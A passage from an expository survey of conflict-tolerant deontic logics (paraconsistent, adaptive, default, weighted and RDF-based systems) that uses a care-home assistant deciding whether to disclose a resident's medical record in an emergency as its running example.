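The care-home assistant can keep reasoning through an emergency in LP because the statement "the record is disclosed" may be both true and false. Allowing this also prevents the assistant from drawing useful conclusions, even when no rules conflict.

### The Smith argument

Deontic logicians often test their systems on the example of a man called Smith. His country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his religion forbids him to fight, so he ought to perform the service. With f for fighting and s for service, the argument goes from O(f∨s) and O¬f to Os, which is a disjunctive syllogism inside the scope of "ought".

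Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, report that Lou Goble requires a conflict-tolerant logic to explain arguments like this one. It must also treat clashes of duties as consistent and avoid deontic explosion. LP-based logics meet the last two demands and fail the one about Smith. Suppose there is one ideal world, in which f is both true and false and s is only false:

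| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| O(f∨s) | both |
| O¬f | both |
| Os | false |

Smith's two duties don't conflict, since he can fulfil both by serving. The argument is still invalid in LP, because a valid argument must hold under every assignment of values, and LP always includes assignments in which f is both true and false. In some of these, the premises hold and the conclusion does not.

### A doctor nobody calls

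Suppose the care home adds a rule that when a resident has a fever, the assistant must send the record to an on-call clinic or telephone the resident's doctor. Let t stand for telephoning the doctor. If a resident has a fever and nobody's life is in danger, the module holds O(d∨t) and O¬d. The assistant can obey both rules by telephoning. The module derives Ot in SDL but not in DLP, the LP-based logic of duty.

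What happens next depends on the action gate:

- With the duty gate, the assistant never telephones, because the module cannot prove Ot.
- The permission gate blocks the call, because DLP does not yield Pt either.
- The prohibition gate would let the assistant telephone, but nothing prompts it to.
- The search gate finds the right answer, because it compares real courses of action, and in each of these the assistant either discloses the record or does not.

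LP also blocks some inferences about facts. If a resident is in the garden or the lounge, and she is not in the garden, a machine using LP cannot derive that she is in the lounge. In *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, Beirlaen and Straßer (2012) call the loss of such inferences "a very high price" for tolerating conflicts.

Designers could rewrite the fever rule with the separate conditional that Mishra and Sarma use, as O(¬d → t). Detachment then works inside the duty, so Ot follows. But the rewritten rule works in only one direction, so an assistant forbidden to telephone could not infer that it must send the record.

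A conditional that always detaches can also let a conflict produce further obligations. Suppose the assistant must log any disclosure, written O(d → l). In an emergency, the module holds both Od and O¬d, and it derives Ol from Od even if the assistant ends up withholding the record. Beirlaen and Straßer count blocking this step as an advantage of LP's own conditional.

### Marking statements by hand

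In logics with a consistency mark, designers can restore the lost inference for chosen statements. If they add O∘d, no ideal world contains both d and ¬d. Since ¬d holds in every ideal world, d holds in none, so t must hold in all of them. The assistant then derives Ot and telephones the doctor.

But O∘d also makes Od and O¬d explode. The designers need the mark on the day of the fever and must not have it on the day of the emergency. They could write ¬e → O∘d, so that the mark applies only when nobody's life is in danger. To write this, however, they would have to foresee the clash, and designers who foresaw it could have restricted the ban to ¬e → O¬d instead.

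Strasser and colleagues make a similar complaint about Goble's DPM logics, in which inheritance needs an explicit permission. Users have to work out which permissions they can safely add, without help from the logic. If the rules contain a hidden conflict over d, adding Pd causes explosion.

### Assuming consistency until a clash appears

Adaptive logics automate the choice. A reasoner using one assumes that statements behave consistently and withdraws an inference only if the premises undermine the assumption behind it. Beirlaen and Straßer build such a logic from three parts:

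- The *lower limit logic* is a weak logic whose inferences are always allowed. Theirs extends LP.
- The *abnormalities* are formulas that the reasoner assumes to be false where it can. Here they are contradictions about a single basic statement, either in the actual world or in other possible situations such as the ideal worlds.
- The *strategy* determines which assumptions to drop when the premises show only that at least one of several abnormalities holds.

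From O(d∨t) and O¬d, their weak logic yields Ot ∨ P(d∧¬d). In words, either the assistant must telephone the doctor or some ideal world contains a contradiction about the record. The reasoner assumes that P(d∧¬d) is false, concludes Ot, and writes the assumption beside it. On the day of the fever, the proof has three lines. If a resident then collapses, Od joins the premises and the proof continues:

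| Line | Formula | Source | Assumed false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(d∨t) | premise | |
| 2 | O¬d | premise | |
| 3 | Ot | 1 and 2 | P(d∧¬d) |
| 4 | Od | premise, added in the emergency | |
| 5 | P(d∧¬d) | 2 and 4 | |

Line 5 is the formula that line 3 assumed to be false. The reasoner therefore marks line 3, and Ot no longer counts as derived.

The assistant can still derive other conclusions. Suppose it must unlock the medicine cabinet (u) or ask a nurse to do it, and must not unlock it itself. Its duty to ask the nurse follows on the assumption that P(u∧¬u) is false, which the emergency does not affect.

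If the premises imply no abnormality or combination of abnormalities, Beirlaen and Straßer's logic yields everything that its classical counterpart does, including all of SDL. An assistant that uses this adaptive logic can thus tolerate conflicts without losing any of SDL's conclusions in ordinary cases. Straßer and colleagues, including Beirlaen, argue that any conflict-tolerant logic should yield SDL's conclusions when the premises are consistent in SDL.

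### What the assumptions cost

A proof can show that something has gone wrong without showing where. Beirlaen and Straßer give an abstract example that fits the care home. Suppose the assistant has these instructions:

- It must send the record to the clinic or telephone the doctor.
- It must send the record to the family or telephone the doctor.
- It must send the record to neither the clinic nor the family.
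- It may send the record to at least one of them.

The permission conflicts with the ban, but it is unclear whether the conflict affects the instruction about the clinic or the one about the family. Under the *reliability* strategy, the reasoner treats both instructions as unreliable and withdraws the duty to telephone. Under the *minimal abnormality* strategy, it assumes that only one of them is affected. In either case, the other instruction still supports telephoning, so the duty stands.

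The minimal abnormality strategy gives more conclusions than the reliability strategy, but Strasser and colleagues describe it as computationally more complex, with a more complicated proof method. Their comparison doesn't indicate how long either would take on a large rule base.

Both strategies make proofs harder to automate. A classical prover can stop as soon as it finds a proof, because nothing it finds later can invalidate it. In an adaptive proof, an unmarked line may become marked as the reasoner derives more from the same premises. It may later lose the mark, for example if the reasoner first shows that one of two abnormalities holds and then finds out which. Beirlaen and Straßer therefore count a conclusion as *finally derived* only if every extension of the proof that marks its line can be extended further to remove the mark. With a duty gate and a time limit, the assistant might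 act on line 3 before the reasoner reaches line 5.

The short proof above also takes Od as given, but the care home's rule is e → Od. With LP's conditional, the reasoner can detach Od only by assuming that e is not both true and false. From the rule, the ban and the report of an emergency, it can prove only that either the record or the emergency involves a contradiction. Under both strategies it then withdraws Od along with Ot, so the emergency rule has no effect in the emergency.

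To avoid this, the designers would need to write rules like e → Od with a conditional that always detaches. Even then, an older problem would remain, because on ordinary days an adaptive reasoner draws all of SDL's conclusions from the two care-home rules, including that no resident's life is in danger.

### Duties of several agents

*A paraconsistent multi-agent framework for dealing with normative conflicts*, by Beirlaen and Straßer, also covers conflicts within and between agents, between groups, and between obligations and permissions. Its logic, too, is paraconsistent with an adaptive extension, and it has a symbol meaning that a particular agent or group brings something about. In their example from Sophocles' *Antigone*, Antigone has a duty to bury her brother and Creon has a duty to prevent it. Neither has conflicting duties of their own, but their duties together lead to explosion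 in the classical version of the system, while the paraconsistent version tolerates them.

The symbol also distinguishes group duties from individual ones. If the assistant and a nurse must lift a resident together, it does not follow that the assistant must lift her alone. The Smith argument also works across agents, under the usual assumption of consistency. If the nurse or the assistant must telephone the doctor, and the nurse must refrain from doing so, then the assistant must telephone.

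### Nair's argument

In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, Nair argues that no deontic logic can account for reasoning with conflicting obligations. He uses "logic" to mean a theory of when the truth of some premises guarantees the truth of a conclusion. Any such theory satisfies *monotonicity*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, and *cut*, which means that a conclusion drawn from some premises can be used as a further premise alongside them.

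Nair then takes two pieces of reasoning that seem plainly good. One is the Smith argument. The other concerns a speed limit: if drivers must drive at less than fifty miles per hour, they must drive at less than a hundred. This is an instance of inheritance, and Nair's proof needs only the special case that goes from Op to O(p∨q). With the medical record and the medicine cabinet, and with ⊢ for "guarantees", the proof runs:

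1. O¬d, O(d∨u) ⊢ Ou (the Smith argument)
2. Od ⊢ O(d∨u) (inheritance)
3. Od, O¬d, O(d∨u) ⊢ Ou (from 1, by monotonicity)
4. Od, O¬d ⊢ O(d∨u) (from 2, by monotonicity)
5. Od, O¬d ⊢ Ou (from 3 and 4, by cut)

Line 5 is deontic explosion. The proof never uses the rule that a contradiction implies every statement, so making the logic paraconsistent does not by itself prevent this result. To avoid line 5, a logic in Nair's sense has to reject line 1 or line 2, whether its base is paraconsistent or classical.

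LP-based logics reject line 1. Robaldo and Pozzato reject line 2 in a rule system for RDF, the standard format for exchanging data on the web. They keep disjunctive syllogism and drop the general step from "p" to "p or q", which also blocks the classical proof of explosion. They drop it because a program applying that step to every stored statement would never finish adding new ones. They also expect that giving up disjunctive syllogism would make sound and complete provers harder to build, because the principle is closely related to the cut rule behind programming languages such as Prolog. They give no measurements, but their system shows that the Smith argument can work in software that does not treat a clash as a contradiction.

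Without the step, a rule that applies when the assistant "has sent the record or telephoned the doctor" would not apply given only a report that it has telephoned. The designers would have to split the rule in two or add a restricted version of the step, which Robaldo and Pozzato allow.

The proof fails for adaptive logics at line 3, because an extra premise can cancel a conclusion, as the emergency cancelled Ot. They are therefore not logics in Nair's narrow sense, although he notes that they resemble his own proposal. His argument shows only that a formal system that handles conflicting duties while keeping both pieces of reasoning must go beyond what the premises guarantee.

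### Reasoning as if from reasons

Nair's alternative starts from a simplified form of the philosopher John Horty's account of how reasons explain obligations. When good reasons conflict, something is obligatory if it follows from at least one consistent set of the things they favour to which no more of those things can be added without inconsistency. Nair then proposes that people reason well about duties if they treat each premise "it ought to be that p" as though there were a good reason for p.

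On the day of the fever, the premises favour d∨t and ¬d. These are consistent and together imply t, so the assistant must telephone. If the only premises are Od and O¬d, the selections are {d} and {¬d}. Neither implies u, so no obligation involving the medicine cabinet follows.

With all three premises, there are two selections, {d∨t, d} and {d∨t, ¬d}. The second implies t, so the assistant keeps the duty to telephone that it lost in the adaptive proof. Nair defends this result with a variant of Smith's case in which a family tradition of military service also obliges Smith to fight. He thinks Smith may still conclude that he ought to serve, because serving is a step in one of his two incompatible plans. This seems right for the care home too, because an assistant that withholds the record already breaks the emergency rule, and if it also fails to telephone, it breaks the fever rule as well.

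Nair avoids explosion by giving up cut. The assistant can derive O(d∨u) from Od, but it may not then use that conclusion as a premise. This matters to programmers because software often stores results for later use. If the module saved O(d∨u) among its rules, {d∨u, ¬d} would become a consistent selection, and the assistant would have a duty to unlock the cabinet. Nair also describes a version that keeps cut and avoids explosion by giving up monotonicity instead, but it no longer yields Smith's conclusion in the case with the family tradition.

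Nair presents his account only for statements of what ought to be, and leaves permissions and more complicated sentences to other work. A rule such as e → Od has to be detached before his method applies. The number of selections also doubles with each unrelated clash between a pair of duties.

Nair concludes that philosophers can be content with weak deontic logics, because a separate account of reasoning explains why Smith's conclusion is a good one. That answer is less satisfying for an engineer using a duty gate, because a weak logic does not give the assistant the duty to telephone, and the designers would have to program the account of reasoning as well. The argument has less force for people who insist on consistent rules, as long as they succeed, because it needs both Od and O¬d. But Nair points out that the same puzzle arises for reasons, and almost everybody accepts that reasons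 can conflict.

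## Conflict tolerance on a classical base

Designers can keep the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything and still try to stop the conflicting obligations Od and O¬d from implying Ou. They can change the rules for combining duties or deriving one duty from another, make duties conditional on circumstances, or let one rule override another. Some of these changes block Ou, but it still follows in one well-known logic.

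### Duties that do not combine

Lou Goble's logic P drops aggregation altogether. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte (2010), in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, explain P in terms of several sources of norms, such as privacy law and hospital policy. Each source has its own acceptable situations, and Op holds if p is true in all the acceptable situations of at least one source. In the care home, one source accepts only situations with disclosure and another only situations without it, so Od and O¬d both hold. Both sources accept some situations in which the cabinet stays locked, so Ou does not hold. The explosion proof that does not use principle D fails at the step to O(d∧¬d), because no single source requires both d and ¬d.

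The Smith argument also fails in P. On the day of the fever, the duty to send the record or telephone the doctor might come from one source and the ban on sending it from another, so P does not yield the duty to telephone. The designers could recover that conclusion by writing both duties as one rule, O((d∨t)∧¬d), but then they would be doing the module's reasoning themselves.

The logic P tolerates only clashes between duties. Suppose the emergency rule allowed disclosure without requiring it (e → Pd). In an emergency, Pd would contradict the ban O¬d, because Pd is short for ¬O¬d, and every statement would follow. Meheus and colleagues give a similar example of a man whose religion forbids him to drink alcohol while his country's law permits it.

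A designer might prefer to restrict aggregation, but allowing it whenever the assistant can fulfil both duties still leads to Ou, as the earlier proof showed. Another version allows it only if the combined act is permitted. Suppose a nurse has asked the assistant to unlock the cabinet, so that Pu holds. In the emergency, the module can then reason:

1. O(d∨u) (from Od, by inheritance)
2. O(¬d∨u) (from O¬d, by inheritance)
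3. O((d∨u)∧(¬d∨u)) (from 1 and 2, by permitted aggregation)
4. Ou (from 3, by inheritance)

The combined content in line 3 is equivalent to u, which is permitted, so the restriction allows the step. The clash therefore turns the nurse's permission into a duty. Meheus and colleagues report Goble's argument that any such test on the combined act has a similar flaw, because a clash makes every act that passes the test obligatory.

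Goble also proposes a logic with two kinds of duty. One holds if at least one source imposes it, as in P, and the other only if every source does. Duties of the stricter kind obey SDL, so the Smith argument works for them. But designers have to know in advance which rules they can safely write as strict duties, because if either of two clashing duties is strict, every statement follows.

Meheus and colleagues automate this choice with an adaptive logic called P2.1r, which treats each duty as the stricter kind until the premises rule this out. It handles the duty to telephone as Beirlaen and Straßer's adaptive logic does, but it has a classical base. If the module accepted as facts both a report that somebody is in danger and a report that nobody is, every conclusion would therefore still follow.

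### Duties that do not spread

Goble's DPM logics, in which inheritance needs an explicit permission, also lose some ordinary inferences. On the day of the fever, DPM.1 combines the two duties into a duty to telephone without sending the record. Deriving Ot, the duty to telephone, from this combined duty requires the premise that the assistant may telephone without sending the record, which nobody is likely to have written down.

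Simpler inferences need such premises too. People would expect a ban on disclosing the record to include a ban on disclosing it by email, but a DPM logic needs the extra premise P¬d (the assistant has no duty to disclose) to infer this. If the designers add P¬d as a standing permission, it will contradict the duty to disclose, Od, that arises in the next emergency.

Another of Goble's logics, BDL, makes the Smith argument an axiom. Robaldo and Pozzato report that Goble's 2013 survey covers twelve logics that revise the principles of duty. Of these, only BDL and a slight variant tolerate conflicts, avoid deontic explosion and also support the Smith argument. BDL keeps aggregation, and a duty to do two things yields a duty to do each. It gives up the step from Op to O(p∨q), so the module can no longer get from Od to O(d∨u), and Nair's proof fails there. The drawback is that a duty to telephone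 the doctor does not yield a duty to telephone or write to the doctor. A rule that applied whenever the assistant had a duty to contact the doctor in either way would then need rewriting.

### Duties tied to circumstances

José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic logic starts from conditional obligations. Each set of circumstances has its own list of obligatory things, and O(p|q) holds if p is on the list for q. Everything on a list must be possible in those circumstances. Under a rule called conditional aggregation, two duties on the same list combine into one only if somebody could fulfil both in those circumstances. A duty carries over to narrower circumstances if somebody could still fulfil it there.

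These conditions suit the holiday cottage example, where there must be no fence, but any fence must be white. The ban on fences does not carry over to cottages that already have a fence, because nobody can comply with it there, so the list for those cottages can include the duty to have a white fence without a clash. Carmo and Jones also distinguish actual duties, which depend on what the agent can still do, from ideal duties, which depend on what was originally possible. If the fence can no longer be removed, the owner has an actual duty to make it white and has broken an ideal duty not to have it. A module could therefore report the violation and still recommend the second-best act.

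The care home is different because the assistant can still obey the ban in an emergency. Even if the designers replace e → Od with O(d|e), the ban carries over and the lists produce a clash:

1. O(¬d|e) (from the ban, carried over to emergencies)
2. O(d|e) (the emergency rule)
3. O(d∨u|e) (from 2, by inheritance)
4. O((d∨u)∧¬d|e) (from 1 and 3, by conditional aggregation)
5. O(u|e) (from 4, by inheritance)

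This is the earlier proof with restricted aggregation, confined to emergencies. Line 4 again requires that the assistant could unlock the cabinet while withholding the record. The module can derive line 5 before any emergency, since the proof does not depend on a resident being in danger. The logic therefore handles contrary-to-duty cases but not a clash between two duties, each of which the agent could still fulfil. This limitation applies to Carmo and Jones's original conditions, which they have since revised.

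Its users have nevertheless called it paraconsistent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, write that its conditional obligations are "of a defeasible and paraconsistent nature" and so suit incomplete and inconsistent knowledge, but they define neither term. Their evidence is that an extended version of the logic remained stable on several versions of Chisholm's paradox, which concerns broken duties.

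The description is loosely accurate, since O(d|e) and O(¬d|e) can both be true in one model without implying a falsehood. But the clash makes every possible act obligatory in an emergency. A contradiction between ordinary facts still implies everything, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encode the logic in classical higher-order logic. Adding premises never removes a conclusion, so "defeasible" probably refers to duties that do not carry over to narrower circumstances.

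### Rules that give way to exceptions

Non-monotonic systems can let the confidentiality rule give way in an emergency, as most people think it should. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, discusses an example from John Horty with three rules of etiquette:

- You must not eat with your fingers.
- You must put your napkin on your lap.
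- If you are served asparagus, you must eat it with your fingers.

When asparagus is served, the ban on eating with one's fingers should lapse, but the duty about the napkin should remain. Similarly, in an emergency the ban on disclosure should lapse, but a duty to keep the medicine cabinet locked should remain.

The older account of conditional duties, which is based on the best situations, has trouble with such exceptions. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall, but everyone does in the best situations with asparagus, then the best situations overall contain no asparagus, so the rules imply that you ought not to be served it. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

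In the care home, the same reasoning yields O¬e, a duty that no resident's life be in danger. This sounds sensible only by coincidence, because if the exception applied when a resident's doctor asked for the record, the module would conclude that the doctor ought not to ask. Carmo and Jones's original conditions also yield O¬e, because the emergency rule implies a general duty either to disclose or to have no emergency, and the ban rules out disclosing.

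Parent uses two rankings, one for how good a situation is and one for how normal it is. A situation does not count as violating a general duty if the agent in it obeys a more specific duty that overrides it. Disclosure in an emergency is then as good as confidentiality on an ordinary day. The ranking by normality is there so that such exceptions do not make the general ban disappear. One rule overrides another if it meets three conditions:

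- Nobody can fulfil both duties.
- The overriding rule applies in more specific circumstances.
- Somebody could still fulfil the general duty in those circumstances.

The emergency rule meets all three conditions, so it overrides the ban. The white-fence rule fails the last condition, because nobody can comply with a ban on fences where there is a fence. The ban therefore stays in force and the owner has violated it, which is the result Prakken and Sergot wanted.

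Specificity cannot settle every conflict, because two promises to do opposite things may be equally specific. In Wright's example of the minor who kills, one statute covers killers and the other covers minors, and neither group includes the other. Wright's example of the soldiers also shows that the more specific rule is not always the right one to follow.

In a defeasible logic, designers can rank the rules. The module accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is weaker. If the emergency rule ranks above the ban, the assistant derives only the duty to disclose. If the designers have not ranked the two rules, it derives neither duty.

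### Credulous and sceptical reasoning

When obligations conflict and none has priority, default logic leaves the conflict unresolved by producing several sets of conclusions, called *extensions*. A default is a rule that applies unless something blocks it, and each extension is a consistent set of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as possible. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) treats obligations and permissions this way on a classical base. Its notation does not need the obligation operator O, because it labels obligations, permissions and facts separately in the conclusions.

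On an ordinary day, the care-home rules have one extension, in which the assistant withholds the record. Unlike in SDL, the ban does not imply that nobody is in danger, because the emergency rule has no effect until e holds.

Now suppose that a resident's life is in danger on the day of the fever, and that another rule requires the cabinet to stay locked. There are two extensions:

| Duty | Extension with disclosure | Extension without disclosure | In both |
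|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the record | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold the record | No | Yes | No |
| Telephone the doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Keep the cabinet locked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A credulous reasoner adopts one extension, as Wright's court does with answer sets. A sceptical reasoner keeps only the duties with a "Yes" in the last column, so it would conclude that the cabinet must stay locked but derive no duty concerning the record. Piazza and Sabatini reject scepticism for norms because it discards viable obligations too early. Sceptical reasoning can still give useful guidance when the extensions share a consequence. If the assistant must stay with the resident and must also fetch a nurse, but cannot do both, each extension implies that the assistant must do at least one of them.

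Piazza and Sabatini count a duty as a credulous consequence if it belongs to at least one extension. By that test, disclosure and withholding are each obligatory, although no extension contains both. A program that checked each duty separately would get two positive results, so it needs to keep track of which extension it is using.

Piazza and Sabatini's main contribution is a proof system that attaches two collections of formulas to each step, one of formulas that must be provable and one of formulas that must not be. In one of their examples, a man who prays must wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night, so "it is night" goes into the second collection. If the care-home designers put e in the second collection for the confidentiality rule, the ban would no longer apply in emergencies, leaving only the extension with disclosure. The reasoner can check a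 derivation against these collections without first constructing every extension.

In this system, adding facts can remove conclusions, but adding rules cannot remove credulous ones, because every extension of the original rule set is contained in some extension of the enlarged one. If a module has only the ban, adding an emergency rule therefore still leaves the duty to withhold the record in one extension. To remove that duty during emergencies, the designers have to edit the ban.

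The system can also reason by default about facts, which Wright's program could not do. Suppose the designers have repaired the ban, and the fall sensor and the nurse disagree about whether there is an emergency. The module could store their reports as facts and treat each report as a default reason to believe its content. This gives one set of beliefs in which there is an emergency and the assistant must disclose the record, and another in which there is no emergency and the assistant must not disclose it. The basic facts still have to be consistent, so the module could not store both e and ¬e as certain.

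Results can also depend on how the designers divide up the rules. If one rule said "withhold the record and keep the cabinet locked", the extension with disclosure would drop the whole rule, including the part about the cabinet. Meheus and colleagues make this objection to a related method by Horty that uses consistent subsets of the premises. In their example, a man named Johnson ought to pay taxes and either fight in the army or perform alternative service, but he also ought neither to pay taxes nor to fight. P2.1r separates the clash over taxes from the rest, and it still follows that he ought to perform the service.

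Meheus and colleagues also describe a conflict among three duties. Bob has promised John to invite him to his party, has made Peter the same promise, and has promised his girlfriend not to invite both. He can keep any two of these promises, so a program that compares rules in pairs would miss the conflict. Default logic would give three extensions, each containing two of the promises.

### Recording conflicts in web data

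Robaldo and Pozzato's rule system for RDF, the web's data format, keeps both duties and labels the conflict. Their main example is a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. One rule requires the occupants to leave and another requires them to stay, and neither is stronger. Robaldo and Pozzato argue that this situation is possible and therefore not contradictory, since the occupants will have to violate one of the rules. They follow the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that two norms conflict if complying with one means violating the other.

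The system stores an act as an item of data, separately from claims that it happens or that it is obligatory. Rules written in SPARQL, the query language for RDF, then add further claims. In the care home, it would work as follows:

1. Disclosure is obligatory, so it is permitted.
2. Withholding is obligatory, so disclosure is not permitted.
3. Another rule finds these two claims and links them with the property "is-in-conflict-with".

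The first two steps would be a contradiction in SDL, but in this rule set they produce only the label, and no rule uses the label to derive a duty about the cabinet. A separate property, "is-in-contradiction-with", marks data that record an act as both having happened and not having happened. Nothing else follows automatically from a contradiction, so the rule set is paraconsistent in practice.

The system also compares how specific the acts are. A duty to pay £3 does not conflict with a ban on paying in cash, because the person can use a card, but a duty to pay £3 in cash does. Similarly, a duty on the assistant to send the record would not conflict with a ban on emailing it. The system also recognizes clashes between permissions and prohibitions, which cause an explosion in P. Other rules cover cases where a physical constraint makes a violation unavoidable, as when the law forbids cash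 and a parking meter accepts only cash.

Robaldo and Pozzato tested the system with a simple Java program that reapplies the rules until they add nothing new. The rules gave the intended answers on small worked examples, including the fire and sandstorm, the payments, and the Smith argument with three more complicated variants. They left efficiency and priorities between rules for later work, so the tests don't show that the system could handle a large body of law.

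The system cannot compare two general rules directly, which is a more serious limitation for finding faults early. It detects the conflict about leaving the building only after the data include a particular person inside it. To check a rule book in advance, somebody would have to invent cases covering every combination of circumstances.

In a later version, Robaldo and Pozzato use RDF* and SPARQL*, extensions that make it easier to record claims about other claims. Their system keeps reasoning despite conflicts in the law, but they still hold that people must eventually remove those conflicts, so their aim is close to Wright's.

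### How the approaches compare

The table covers conflicts in which no duty has priority over another. "Ordinary inferences" are those that SDL allows when the rules do not conflict. The adaptive logics appear separately because they recover inferences that are lost in the logics they are built on.

| Approach | Does a clash of duties stay contained? | Do contradictory facts stay contained? | Ordinary inferences lost | Can new information withdraw a conclusion? |
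|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goble's P | Yes | No | The Smith argument and others that combine duties | No |
| Goble's DPM logics | Yes | No | Inheritance and the Smith argument, unless designers add permissions | No |
| Carmo and Jones's original logic | No, every possible act becomes obligatory | No | Reasoning from a duty back to the facts, with conditional duties | No |
| Default logic, credulous | Yes, within each extension | Only if stored as reports | Reasoning from a duty back to the facts | Yes, new facts can |
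| Default logic, sceptical | Yes, but both clashing duties disappear | Only if stored as reports | Reasoning from a duty back to the facts | Yes |
| Paraconsistent logic (DLP or DmbC) | Yes | Yes | The Smith argument, unless the logic has consistency marks and designers add them | No |
| Adaptive logic based on P | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Adaptive logic based on LP | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

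## Choosing an action when both duties stand

In a logic that tolerates conflicts, the care-home assistant can conclude during an emergency that it must disclose the record (Od) and must not (O¬d), without also deriving unrelated duties, such as one about the medicine cabinet. But it still has to either send the record to the waiting ambulance crew or withhold it. Neither duty cancels the other, so designers have to add a way to choose. They can rank the duties, assign a penalty for violating each one, or have the assistant ask a person.

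### Tolerance without guidance

Peterson avoids deontic explosion with a substructural logic, which limits how a proof may reuse or discard its premises. He traces the explosion to a single rule for "or" and leaves that rule out.

Suppose an assistant must disclose a record in an emergency but must keep any record marked "confidential" private. If there is an emergency and the record is marked "confidential", Peterson's logic yields a contradiction because he keeps principle D. No unrelated duty follows from the contradiction, but the assistant still has no instruction about what to do.

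Adding a more specific rule does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the designers add a rule that the assistant must call the manager in an emergency involving a confidential record. A proof in this logic can use each fact only once, so the module can use the two facts to derive either the contradiction or the duty to call, but not both. According to Peterson, someone outside the system has to choose between them.

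An extra fact can also stop the module from deriving a duty on its own. If there is an emergency and it is Tuesday, the module can derive "it is Tuesday and the assistant must disclose" but not "the assistant must disclose". Peterson wants this restriction because an extra fact sometimes matters. In his example, a police officer waves a self-driving car to the right at a red light without noticing a pedestrian in its path. But the logic does not distinguish the pedestrian from the day of the week, so a person has to specify which facts are relevant.

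Peterson concludes that logic alone cannot tell us how to act and that automated normative reasoning would need constant interaction between people and machines. An emergency may leave no time for that, so designers have to settle some cases in advance.

### Ranking the duties

Kulicki and Trypuz (2019), in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, propose a "Deontic Machine" that could control or assess a self-driving car. It combines W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties with a logic that assigns values to acts. In the four-valued version of this logic, an act can be obligatory, forbidden, neutral or conflicting (both obligatory and forbidden). An earlier paper, *Doing the right things*, credits Belnap's logic as the inspiration for a four-valued system.

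The logic also needs a rule for combining the verdicts of different norms. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) describes three such rules that Kulicki and Trypuz introduced in 2016, and adds a fourth. The table applies these rules to a case where privacy law forbids disclosure and house policy requires it.

| Rule | Combined value of disclosing | What the assistant should do |
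|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | Withhold the record |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | Disclose the record |
| Neutral | Conflicting, treated as neutral | Either |
| Realistic, with privacy law ranked higher | Forbidden | Withhold the record |
| Realistic, with house policy ranked higher | Obligatory | Disclose the record |
| Realistic, with no ranking | Conflicting | Unsettled |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules always give an answer, but neither accounts for how serious the consequences are. Under the pessimistic rule, the assistant lets a resident die to keep a record private. Under the optimistic rule, the assistant would enter a burning room if it had a duty to fetch a blanket from it, even though another rule tells it to avoid the room.

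The neutral rule leaves the assistant free to do either. Glavaničová and Pascucci object that this makes a conflict look like a matter of indifference. They give the example of Richard, who has promised to meet his friends in the centre of Bayreuth and his supervisor at the university, both at 3 p.m. If being in the centre counted as neutral, like an ordinary stroll, he would have no reason to handle his promises differently in future.

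Their own rule ranks the sources of norms and follows the higher-ranked one. If the two sources cannot be compared, the act keeps the value "conflicting". They suggest that an engineer who receives incompatible instructions from a self-driving car's software should report the inconsistency even before anyone knows how to resolve it.

Under this ranking, if the higher source treats an act as neutral, the combined value is neutral, even if the lower source forbids the act. Suppose house policy forbids the assistant to unlock the medicine cabinet, and privacy law, which ranks higher, does not mention cabinets. If the designers record unlocking it as neutral under that law, the ban disappears. To avoid this, they would need to distinguish acts that the law deliberately leaves open from acts that it does not cover.

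A ranking of sources also cannot settle a conflict between rules from the same source. If both care-home rules came from house policy, Glavaničová and Pascucci would have the staff revise the policy or add a rule for resolving conflicts within it.

### Putting a price on each violation

Another method gives each rule a weight and chooses the act with the lowest total weight of broken rules. Suppose the confidentiality rule has weight 3 and the rule requiring help has weight 8. Disclosing the record breaks only the first rule and withholding it breaks only the second, so the assistant discloses it.

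| Cost of each disclosed record | Cost of withholding help | Records the crew needs | Total cost of disclosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | Disclose |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | Withhold |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 | Withhold |

When only two violations are possible, the result depends on the order of the weights, so 3 and 8 give the same result as 1 and 2. The sizes of the weights matter when violations add up. In the last row, the crew needs the records of three people who ate the same meal to treat one of them, and the assistant refuses because three small violations outweigh one large one. If the designers had ranked the emergency rule above confidentiality instead of weighting the two rules, no number of records would outweigh it.

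Answer set programming can express both methods. Unlike the hard constraints of Gupta and colleagues, soft constraints, written with `:~`, let the solver break a rule at a price:

```
e.                        % a resident's life is in danger
{d}.                      % the solver may include d or leave it out
:~ d. [3@1, ban]          % disclosing costs 3
:~ e, not d. [8@1, help]  % withholding help costs 8
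```

The program has two answer sets, {e, d} with a penalty of 3 and {e} with a penalty of 8, and the solver selects the one with the lower penalty. The number after the @ sign is a priority level. If the designers changed `8@1` to `8@2`, the solver would first minimize the penalty for withholding help and use the confidentiality penalty only to break ties.

A weighted rule always finds an act whose violated duties have the lowest total weight, but the rule is only as good as its weights. Wright would object to programmers choosing the weights when the rules are laws. When acts tie, the choice depends on the solver's search order.

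### When the assistant is unsure of the facts

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, apply the weighted rule to agents with incomplete information. "Doxastic" means "concerning belief". Their logic has a classical base, but a duty can apply only to a single act or to another duty. Designers therefore cannot write O(d∧¬d) or O(d∨u), which blocks both versions of the explosion proof. The logic also treats "disclosure is obligatory" and "disclosure is forbidden" as separate basic statements, so both can be true without contradiction.

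To set up a decision problem, a designer lists:

- the facts that the agent cannot change, including its own beliefs
- the choices open to it
- the rules, each with a positive whole number as its weight

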